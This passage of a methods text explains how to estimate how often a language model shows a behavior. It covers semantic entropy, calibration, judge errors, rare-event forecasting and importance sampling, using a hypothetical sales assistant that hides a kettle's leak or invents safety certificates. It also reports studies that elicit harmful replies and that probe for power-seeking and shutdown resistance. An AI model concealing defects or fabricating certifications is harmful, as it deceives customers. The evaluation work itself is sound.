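| "Please list any issues with this kettle." | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

The assistant admits the leak in 33 of 60 replies, or 55 percent. If the supplier drops the refusals and the unclear replies, the figure becomes 33 of 48, or 69 percent. The right figure depends on what the supplier wants to know. If it wants to know how often customers find out about the leak, refusals belong in the denominator, because a customer who hears "I can't comment on defects" doesn't learn about it. Dropping refusals can also mislead when comparing two versions of the assistant. If retraining turned all 15 concealments into refusals, the second figure would rise from 69 to 100 percent, although customers would hear about the leak as often as before.

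Unclear replies, such as "Many customers prefer the steel model", may belong to the behavior class. Counting all of them as admissions gives 65 percent and counting none gives 55, so the supplier can report that range. If the range is too wide to be useful, the definition of an admission should be refined.

The leading question gets very different replies from the other five versions. If half of all customers ask the leading question and the rest use the other five equally, the average falls from 55 to 37 percent. More sampling wouldn't show which average is right, but the shop's chat logs might. The 55 percent has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, which covers only chance variation in the replies to these six versions, not the other ways a customer might ask.

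### Semantic entropy

The supplier knew which classes it wanted before sampling. Kuhn and colleagues developed a method for cases without predefined classes, such as open questions with an unknown range of answers. It samples replies, groups those that mean the same, and calculates how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* (2024), which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) summarizes. Researchers mainly use this measure of spread to predict when an answer is likely to be wrong.

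The grouping relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate model, trained for this task, labels the relation between two replies as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two replies belong together only if each entails the other. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to the same question. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" entails "It's Paris", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict test would separate them. The procedure takes the replies one at a time and adds each to an existing group or starts a new one.

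Each group $c$ then gets a weight $w_c$. In the version that Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, set out, the weight comes from the string probabilities of the sampled replies:

$$w_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in c}P(s_i)}{\sum_j P(s_j)}$$

A simpler version uses the fraction of replies that fall in the group, which doesn't require token probabilities. The semantic entropy is

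$$H=-\sum_c w_c\log w_c$$

It is zero when every reply has the same meaning, and it grows as the replies spread over more meanings or spread more evenly.

Suppose 20 replies from the sales assistant contain just six wordings.

| Reply | Meaning | Times sampled | String probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the lid leaks." | leak | 5 | 0.20 |
| "Some water escapes around the lid when you pour." | leak | 4 | 0.15 |
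| "I should mention that the lid isn't watertight." | leak | 3 | 0.10 |
| "The main complaint is a drip from the lid." | leak | 2 | 0.05 |
| "No, it has no known problems." | no fault | 4 | 0.15 |
| "Not that I'm aware of." | no fault | 2 | 0.05 |

Treating each wording as its own class gives an entropy of 1.7 nats, about what 5.7 equally likely wordings would give. After grouping by meaning, 14 replies mean that the lid leaks and six mean that it has no fault. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.6 nats, equivalent to 1.8 equally likely meanings. The other 1.1 nats come from different wordings of the same meaning. Averaging the earlier identity for a string's log-probability over replies gives this split, in which the entropy of the wordings equals the entropy of the meanings plus the average entropy of the wordings within a meaning.

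Weights from string probabilities give nearly the same result here. Counting each wording once gives a total probability of 0.50 for the admissions and 0.20 for the denials, or weights of 0.71 and 0.29. The six wordings cover 0.70 of the total probability, so the true chance of an admission must be between 0.50 and 0.80.

When replies are long, weighting them by count and by string probability can give very different results. Suppose ten sampled replies are all different, and nine are long admissions, each with a probability near $10^{-12}$, while one is a short denial with a probability of 0.1. Counting gives the denial a weight of 0.1, which is correct. Weighting by string probability gives it almost 1, because the formula leaves out the enormous number of similar admissions that were not sampled. Averaging log-probabilities over length reduces this distortion, but the averages are no longer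 probabilities. Counting is therefore the better way to estimate how often a behavior occurs.

### What the entropy leaves out

Semantic entropy measures how widely replies spread over meanings, but not which meaning is most likely. If retraining reversed the assistant's habits, so that it denied the fault 70 percent of the time and admitted it 30 percent, the entropy would still be 0.6. The entropy would be zero for an assistant that always concealed the leak and also for one that always admitted it.

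A model can also be consistently wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Qwen model. On a math question, the model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so the semantic entropy was low. On an opinion question, the wording varied widely but the answers shared one stance. Semantic entropy would correctly show that consistency, but it would not identify the stance. For a disposition, the class frequencies are therefore the result to report, and the entropy is at most a supplement.

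### The probability of a single answer

If the purpose is to predict errors, grouping by meaning may not be worth the trouble. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose using the log-probability of one answer, the one that greedy decoding produces:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t}\log\max_{y_t}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1\dots y_{t-1})$$

A high value means that even this answer was improbable. The theoretical argument is that scoring predictions logarithmically leads to entropy, which depends on every possible reply, while scoring them simply as right or wrong leads to a different measure of uncertainty, one minus the probability of the most likely reply. Greedy decoding usually comes close to that reply. In simulations with small artificial distributions, where the true values could be calculated, greedy decoding estimated the highest probability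 accurately, while estimates of entropy from a few samples varied a great deal.

Aichberger and colleagues tested the measure on trivia, web search questions and elementary math with six models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba series. The competing methods sampled ten replies per question. The table gives the chance that a method assigns higher uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one, averaged over all settings. Guessing would score 0.5.

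| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entropy over strings | 0.677 |
| Semantic entropy, string-probability weights | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, length-averaged weights | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.707 |
| Log-probability of the greedy answer | 0.721 |

The single answer did best in 13 of 18 settings, including ten of the 12 with short phrases as answers but only three of the six with full sentences. This pattern fits the fact that a string's probability is the probability of its meaning multiplied by that wording's share of it. A short factual answer has few plausible wordings, and the top wording's share probably doesn't vary much from question to question, so string probability ranks the questions in nearly the same order as the probability of the meaning would. Full sentences leave more room for the share to vary.

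Later results are less favorable. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared the measure with many others on five models and six sets of questions, and three methods based on sampled replies ranked above it. The differences among the leading methods were small, so a researcher who only needs to flag doubtful answers could reasonably choose the one that needs the least compute.

The greedy answer's probability is still not an estimate of a disposition. It can be used to rank questions by how likely the model is to be wrong, and a ranking can be good even if every probability is far too low. The greedy answer may not show the more common behavior, as in the earlier example with one way to conceal the leak and ten ways to admit it. Aichberger and colleagues mention a counterpart that uses the probability of the most likely group of responses with the same meaning, which would again require sampling,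 but they leave it to future work.

### When class probabilities match the facts

The probability that a model's replies fall in a class is a fact about the model. Whether it also corresponds to anything outside the model is a question of calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied it with a function $B$ that assigns every reply $z$ to a question $x$ to one of a finite set of classes. The probability of class $k$ is

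$$\sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

This has the same form as action likelihood, but the class probabilities add up to 1 because $B$ assigns every reply to exactly one class. The theory allows any function $B$. In the experiments, $B$ reduced each reply to a short answer, so "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both became "Paris". A model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often that class is right. For example, on questions where its confidence is 70 percent, the class should be right 70 percent of the time.

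Training does not explicitly target this match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but there is a proposed reason to expect it. Suppose a model has 70 percent confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60 percent of them right. Lowering the probability of every string in its favored class on those questions would improve its predictions of the training text. Ordinary pretraining rewards better next-token prediction, so it should rarely leave such an easy improvement undone. But the model has to make the adjustment through its token probabilities, starting with the first token, so it can do this only if it can already predict which class its answer will fall in.

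Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be well calibrated when they answer directly. They expected that calibration might fail after preference training or reinforcement learning, which don't reward accurate prediction of text. They thought it might also fail when a model reasons at length, because its final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning begins. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when this kind of easy improvement is unavailable. The other steps in their argument have partial proofs and experimental support.

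The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies per question on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked for answers as a single word, a sentence or a chain of reasoning. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO.

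When base models worked through school math problems step by step, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next one. These models were underconfident, since their accuracy was much higher than the share of replies that gave the most common answer.

The researchers also tested this explanation. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to produce each model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. The more closely a model could match its own distribution this way, the better calibrated it was.

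Poor calibration after DPO doesn't make sampling an inaccurate measure of dispositions. If 55 percent of an assistant's replies admit the leak, then 55 percent is its behavior probability, however it was trained, and there is no right answer to compare it with. But preference training can break the link between a model's frequencies and its training text, so a finished assistant's frequencies describe only the assistant. A calibrated base model keeps that link. Suppose it continues transcripts of sales conversations, and for some of them it gives 70 percent to concealment as the most likely class. Then the salesperson concealed the fault in about 70 percent of those transcripts.

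### Classes that the sample missed

Small samples miss some meanings altogether, and McCabe and Huang point out that studies of semantic entropy typically use only about ten replies per question. The usual calculation assigns zero probability to the missing meanings, so it underestimates the entropy on average.

A sample of replies can miss some classes of meaning, just as a few sweeps of a net can miss some species of insect. The total probability of the unseen classes is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of classes that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. Suppose ten replies from the sales assistant are six admissions, two denials, one refusal and one recommendation of a rival shop. Two classes appear once, so the estimated chance that the next reply belongs to a new class is 2/10, or 20 percent. The estimate is crude, since it would be zero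 if every class in the sample appeared twice and 100 percent if all ten replies were in different classes.

McCabe and Huang look for a value that is consistent with itself. Let $\hat p_u$ be the observed frequency of class $u$ in $n$ replies, and suppose there are $\nu$ unseen classes with total probability $m$. Scale the observed frequencies down by $1-m$, divide $m$ equally among the unseen classes, and calculate how much probability a new sample of $n$ replies would be expected to miss. The estimate is the $m$ for which the answer is $m$ again:

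$$m=(1-m)\sum_u \hat p_u\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_u\big)^n+m\left(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\right)^n$$

For the ten replies above and two unseen classes, the solution is about 0.17, a little below the Good–Turing estimate. In practice $\nu$ is unknown, so the method has to estimate it too.

In simulations with ten samples, the corrected entropy was far more accurate than the plain calculation when there were more classes than samples. With equally common classes, the correction reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49. It improved predictions of a model's wrong answers only slightly. Five of the corrected estimators had practically identical scores, though all beat both standard forms of semantic entropy.

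This bias doesn't affect the estimated frequency of a class that the researcher defined in advance. Ten replies give a noisy but unbiased estimate of how often the assistant admits the leak. The missing mass matters when the researcher derives the list of classes from the sample. A supplier that built its categories from ten replies might never think to check whether the assistant blames customers for the leak.

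### What counts as the same meaning

Every method that groups replies by meaning needs a test of whether two replies mean the same thing, and the available tests give different results. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives cases where two-way entailment separates answers that a reader would group together. In one, two replies identify the same traits of mammals, but the second correctly adds "like humans and dogs", so entailment fails in one direction.

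An alternative is to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and to group replies whose embeddings are close. This errs in the opposite direction from entailment, merging answers that contradict each other rather than splitting answers that agree. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested both approaches on sets of 1,000 pairs. When one correct answer was terse and the other a wordy full sentence, entailment models gave the pair an average similarity of only 0.29. A general-purpose embedding model gave 0.91 for pairs that differed only in the key fact.

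Raveendran and colleagues note that merging different meanings makes entropy too low and splitting paraphrases makes it too high. They still prefer grouping by embeddings, partly because each group has an actual reply at its center that a person can read.

Hoche and colleagues trained a new embedding model to compare answers to the same question. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had a judge mark each one right or wrong, and trained the embedding model to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Using this comparison in seven existing methods improved the results in 120 of 126 tests. Semantic entropy's score for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that the field has worked on how to summarize comparisons when the weak point was the comparisons themselves, and the size and consistency of the gains support that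 conclusion.

Their training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is reasonable for questions about capital cities. But a question that tests candor has no single correct answer. "Yes, the lid leaks" and "Some customers report a drip, but only when the kettle is overfull" both belong to the behavior class, but they make different claims, so a perfect test of equivalence would separate them.

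Putting replies with the same meaning in separate groups can change the apparent result. In the sample of 20 replies, suppose the test puts each of the four wordings of the admission in its own group but keeps the two wordings of the denial together. The denials form the largest group, with six replies, because the most common admission has only five. The assistant appears to favor concealment, although it admits the leak 70 percent of the time. This is another case of surface form competition, but between groups of replies instead of single strings.

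A one-way test is therefore better for a behavior, such as checking whether each reply tells the customer that the lid leaks. Both admissions above pass, whatever else they add. A judge with a clear definition applies this kind of test, which needs one comparison per reply instead of one for every pair of replies.

Human judgment remains the standard even for deciding whether two responses mean the same thing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human rater's. Entailment models, a language model and a method based on embeddings agreed with the rater on roughly 80 to 90 percent of pairs.

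### How far judges disagree

Judges of behavior also make errors. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges of harmful replies, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite and one from StrongREJECT. They ran ten kinds of attack on 25 models and used both judges to rate all 5,269,564 replies. StrongREJECT's judge, which defines harm more strictly, consistently reported fewer successful attacks.

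The gap between the judges varied by up to 25 percent for specific attacks and up to 24 percent across models, so it doesn't fully cancel when two models are compared. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, probably because new training changes how a model writes, and some of its replies no longer resemble those the judge was trained on. Training can therefore change the judge's error rate, just as it changes the wording share. A supplier that retrains its assistant to sound warmer can't assume that a judge that worked on the old version works equally well on the new one.

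Beyer and colleagues also give a case where human judgment changed a conclusion. In OpenAI's published results for its o1 model, an automated judge rated 87.5 percent of o1's replies to harmful requests as safe, against 78.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 313 requests, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Human reviewers rated more of both models' replies as safe, and the increase was larger for Claude. Their figures were 92 percent for o1 and 90 percent for Claude, a difference that chance easily explains.

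### False positives and rare behavior

Even a judge that is nearly always right can be useless for a rare behavior. Let $p$ be the true rate of the behavior, $t$ the fraction of real cases that the judge catches, and $f$ the fraction of other replies that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is

$$p\,t+(1-p)\,f$$

Suppose the assistant invents a safety certificate in one reply out of 10,000, and the judge catches 90 percent of these replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Of 100,000 replies, ten contain an invented certificate, and the judge flags nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990. The reported rate is 1.01 percent, about a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies contains an invented certificate.

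Comparing two versions of the assistant doesn't help. If retraining made the behavior ten times rarer, the expected number of flagged replies would fall from 1,009 to 1,001, which is too small a change to distinguish from random variation between samples. The same judge would be adequate for a common behavior, since it would report a true rate of 30 percent as 27.7 percent.

Solving the formula for $p$ gives a correction:

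$$p=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{t-f}$$

This works only if the researcher knows $f$ very precisely. Checking the judge on 1,000 harmless replies would typically produce about ten false positives and give an estimate of $f$ with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, about 30 times the rate the researcher is trying to measure.

Sampling many replies per question makes a false positive more likely. Beyer and colleagues warn of this problem in attacks that keep trying until the judge reports a success. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of replies, a model that never misbehaves has a 72 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 128 replies. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of replies has the same chance with a judge that makes no mistakes, so getting at least one flag doesn't show whether the model misbehaved or the judge was wrong.

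Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 replies by hand for any new attack or defense. For a rare behavior, reading every flagged reply is more useful than reading a random hundred. In the certificate example, a random hundred would contain no false positives 37 percent of the time. Reading all 1,009 flagged replies, about 1 percent of the sample, would identify the nine real cases among them, though the judge's misses would still make the estimate slightly too low. Generating 100,000 replies to find nine would take more resources than reading the flagged ones. Some methods try to avoid this by sampling rare replies more often and then reweighting them.

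## Estimating the probability of rare behaviors

Suppose the supplier samples 1,000 replies and none of them contains an invented safety certificate. If the assistant invents one with probability $p$, then $n$ independent replies contain none with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

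A thousand replies without the behavior are consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million such replies. Measuring a rate of one in a million takes far more, because the relative error of a sampled rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of occurrences. An error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 occurrences, or 100 million replies. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would produce the behavior once a day on average.

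Small samples miss many harmful replies, even from models with safety training. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected the greedy reply and 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one reply the judge rated harmful.

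| Model | Greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of the increase may come from judging errors, since even a very low rate of false positives adds up over 10,000 replies.

This experiment took more than 15 million replies, which is beyond most test budgets. Researchers understandably return to string probabilities, which they can calculate with little compute however rare the reply.

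### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues used string probabilities for most of their forecasts of the worst result among tens of thousands of queries. Their proxy for each query's elicitation probability (its behavior probability) was the probability of an exact output, the probability of a keyword, or the fraction of sampled replies that showed the behavior. If the behavior is inventing a safety certificate, these could be the probability of "Yes, it has a safety certificate.", the probability of "certificate" after "Yes, it has a safety", and the fraction of sampled replies that claim a certificate.

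The forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test set. Each elicitation probability $p$ becomes a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the tail is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

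$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. That score gives their forecast of the worst elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor.

Suppose the supplier tests 1,000 ways of asking about safety. One in a hundred gives the target string a probability above one in a million, and one in a thousand gives it a probability above one in ten thousand. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will give the string a probability of 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 will give it 1.7 percent.

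For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using up to 1,000 queries to predict results for at least 10,000. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries influenced its forecasts as much as extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

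| Forecast | Proxy | Straight line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst elicitation probability among the queries | exact output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one reply per query | exact output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The straight line's forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72 percent of the time, which suggests that the rest missed by a factor of thousands on average. Its forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

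The last row of the table covers a risk that exists even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that the behavior occurs at least once is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues also forecast which answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet would favor on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown, under different system prompts. The average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior on open-ended prompts.

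### A good forecast of the wrong quantity

In a smaller test, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. They drew 100 replies to each query, or 500 for substances where almost no query had produced a keyword. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among up to 10,000. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

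The test of sampled behavior had much less room for large logarithmic errors than the test of exact outputs, because a nonzero frequency in 500 replies can't be lower than 0.002, while the exact outputs had probabilities spread over many orders of magnitude. Using the highest frequency in the test set as the forecast, with no extrapolation, gave an error of only 0.47. The tests also differed in their models, substances and number of queries. The results therefore don't show that sampled behavior is ten times easier to forecast than a string.

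In absolute terms, however, errors were smaller for the exact outputs, averaging less than 0.02, mainly because the probabilities were so small. For the sampled replies, the average is 0.172 in the paper's main text and 0.12 in its appendix.

More importantly, the main experiments compare a string's forecast probability with its actual probability. Suppose the supplier's line correctly predicts that "Yes, it has a safety certificate." will have a probability of 1.7 percent on the worst of 100,000 queries. The forecast would be equally accurate whether the assistant invented a certificate in 2 percent of its replies to that query or in 90 percent. Another query might elicit an invented certificate every time and still rank near the bottom by the string's probability. As with extrapolation across model sizes, a forecast for the string applies to the behavior only if the wording share is stable.

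Jones and colleagues scored exact outputs and sampled replies on different models, so their results don't show whether the two measures rank queries in the same order. The Haiku test is better evidence that a straight-line fit can forecast behavior, but it still relies on keywords.

### Importance sampling

Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a cheaper way to measure the behavior itself. The researcher samples replies from a second model that is more inclined to the behavior, and a judge decides which of them count. Each reply that counts then gets a weight that corrects for how much more often the inclined model produces it. If the assistant gives reply $s$ with probability $p(s)$ and the inclined model gives it with probability $q(s)$, the estimate from $n$ replies is

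$$\hat P(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\in B]$$

The estimate is right on average because $q$ cancels. The inclined model produces reply $s$ with probability $q(s)$, and multiplying this by the weight leaves $p(s)$. Summing $p(s)$ over every reply in the behavior class gives the probability of the behavior.

Suppose the assistant invents a safety certificate in one reply out of 10,000, using three wordings, and the inclined model invents one in half its replies. The table shows a typical sample of 20 replies from the inclined model.

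| Reply | Assistant | Inclined model | Weight | Times sampled | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it has a safety certificate." | 0.00006 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4 | 0.0012 |
| "It's certified to the highest safety standard." | 0.00003 | 0.20 | 0.00015 | 4 | 0.0006 |
| "An independent laboratory has certified it." | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Harmless replies | 0.9999 | 0.50 | not counted | 10 | 0 |

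The weights add up to 0.0020, and dividing by 20 gives 0.0001, the true rate. Twenty replies from the assistant itself would almost certainly have contained no invented certificate. Plain sampling would need about 148,000 replies to match the precision of these 20.

This is a good use of string probability. Each reply's log-probability determines its weight, and no single wording has to represent the rest. The judge classifies each reply by its meaning.

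Real replies are longer, so their weights vary more. If two 200-token replies differ by 5 percent per token in the ratio of the two models' probabilities, their weights differ by a factor of about 17,000. A few replies can then determine the whole estimate. Judging errors also distort the estimate more here. A harmless reply in the example would have a weight of about 2, so one wrongly flagged reply in a sample of 1,000 would add 0.002 to the estimate, twenty times the true rate.

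### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five models and 313 requests. They drew 1,000 replies per request from an inclined version of each model, and most of the resulting estimates agreed with those from their 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

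They also measured sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. A judge model rated each reply for the trait and for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits.

These checks are less informative for the rarest behavior, where the method is most needed. If 10,000 plain samples include ten harmful replies, the true rate could be from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. For one request, they estimate a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$ that Phi-4 would respond harmfully. Ten thousand samples with no harmful reply would show only that the probability is below about $3\times10^{-4}$.

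The estimates also varied widely with the wording of the request, so a tiny probability for one prompt is weak evidence that the model will respond safely to similar prompts. Another language model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million for the original to 28 percent for the worst rewording. Plain sampling supported the general pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 11 percent of a subset of original requests and to 61 percent of their worst rewordings.

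Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a probability of harm no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions were accurate, although the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which would have made the task easier. The method still improves on forecasting from strings, because it forecasts the probability of harm in any wording the judge recognizes.

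The method requires access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They propose extending it to reasoning models by including the reasoning in each weight, which would make the strings much longer and would probably make the weights more uneven.

### When the inclined model misses a wording

Importance sampling works only if the inclined model can produce every reply in the behavior class that the assistant can produce. A reply with zero probability under the inclined model never enters the estimate, and one with a very low probability rarely does, which is nearly as bad.

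Suppose the assistant also writes "This kettle has passed every official test." with a probability of 0.0003, and the judge counts this as an invented certificate. The true rate is now 0.0004. If the inclined model tends to use the word "certified" and gives this reply a probability of one in a million, 99.9 percent of samples of 1,000 replies won't contain it. In those cases, the supplier will get an estimate of about 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. In the other 0.1 percent of samples, the reply appears with a weight of 300 and raises the estimate to about 0.3.

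These results average to the right answer over endless repetitions, but the supplier runs the test only once. The usual sample would look normal because it would contain hundreds of invented certificates with similar weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the inclined model often shows the behavior.

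Under-coverage brings back part of the problem with target strings, because the estimate again depends on which wordings the researcher's method covers. The supplier can look for gaps by collecting varied wordings of the false claim, computing the probability of each under both models, and checking whether any would have a very large weight. This can't rule out gaps, because the supplier might not think of the missing wordings either.

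*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* samples rare replies without using a separate model inclined to produce them. The method starts with one reply, cuts it at some point, and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, and over many repetitions this favors replies with the rare property. The study collects samples with several strengths of this preference, from none to strong, then combines and reweights them. It tested the method on a small story-writing model, with reading difficulty as one of the rare properties.

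### Spending more samples on promising replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation. The method samples only from the original model, but pauses at intervals to choose which unfinished replies to sample more heavily.

Suppose the supplier starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few words. Five have begun to discuss safety tests, and 95 have not. The supplier then makes 50 copies from each group, choosing at random which reply to copy each time. The copies share their group's total weight equally, so each gets 0.05/50 = 0.001 in the first group and 0.95/50 = 0.019 in the second. The model continues all 100 copies, and the process repeats until the replies are complete.

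The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that show the behavior. If four replies from the promising group invent a certificate and none from the other group do, the estimate is 0.004. Ordinary sampling with 100 replies could not give an estimate between 0 and 0.01.

The estimate is right on average however the supplier forms the groups, because copying never changes a group's total weight. But bad grouping makes the estimate noisier. If a reply in the unpromising group contained an invented certificate, it would add 0.019 to the estimate, almost twice what it would add in ordinary sampling. The judge's score for the first few words is often uninformative, since they may contain no sign of what is coming. Liu and colleagues therefore group the early text by the model's internal representations and switch to the judge's score later.

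They tested the method on a small story-writing model that rarely produced toxic text. For one prompt, the reference rate was $1.24\times10^{-5}$, or 13 toxic stories in about a million. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the table summarizes 40 runs. Efficiency is relative to plain sampling, so an efficiency of 2 means the method needs half as many samples for the same precision.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency |
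|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | $1.67\times10^{-5}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | about 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | $2.14\times10^{-5}$ | $7.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | $1.86\times10^{-5}$ | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, best combined grouping | $1.29\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 2.16 |

Liu and colleagues give no efficiency for importance sampling, but the standard deviations imply a value of about 0.6. Two other combined groupings had efficiencies of 2.02 and 1.01. So weighted ensemble sampling roughly halved the number of samples needed at best, and poor grouping made it much worse than plain sampling. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the rate being estimated. Liu and colleagues report that their average was only 4 percent from the reference, but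 that reference is based on 13 occurrences and could easily be wrong by a quarter.

Another experiment tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. The reference comes from 10,000 plain samples, and all figures are percentages.

| Type of request | Reference | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble, combined grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
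| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 2.13 | 3.19 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference in all three cases. But the first two behaviors are common enough for plain sampling, whose estimates would have varied about as much, or slightly less, between runs of 1,024 samples. The weighted ensemble's estimates varied clearly less only for the rarest behavior, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points compared with an expected 0.16 for plain sampling. Importance sampling did much worse here than in the experiments of Angell and colleagues, so how much it reduces the sampling needed may depend heavily on the prompt and on how well the inclined model suits that prompt.

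Weighted ensemble sampling showed its clearest advantage when Liu and colleagues reused the same samples with a wider definition of the behavior, lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted. With the widest definition, the reference rate was $2.89\times10^{-4}$. Importance sampling gave $1.21\times10^{-4}$, less than half the reference, and one weighted ensemble version gave $2.85\times10^{-4}$. The inclined model mostly produced stories that met the original definition and rarely produced the milder ones. The supplier would have the same problem if it decided, after sampling, that vague claims about safety tests should count too.

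Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't need token probabilities, because it calculates the statistical weights from the number of copies. Grouping by internal representations requires access to the model's parameters, but grouping by the judge's score doesn't. The researcher must still be able to give the model an unfinished reply to continue, which some commercial services no longer allow.

### Rare prompts

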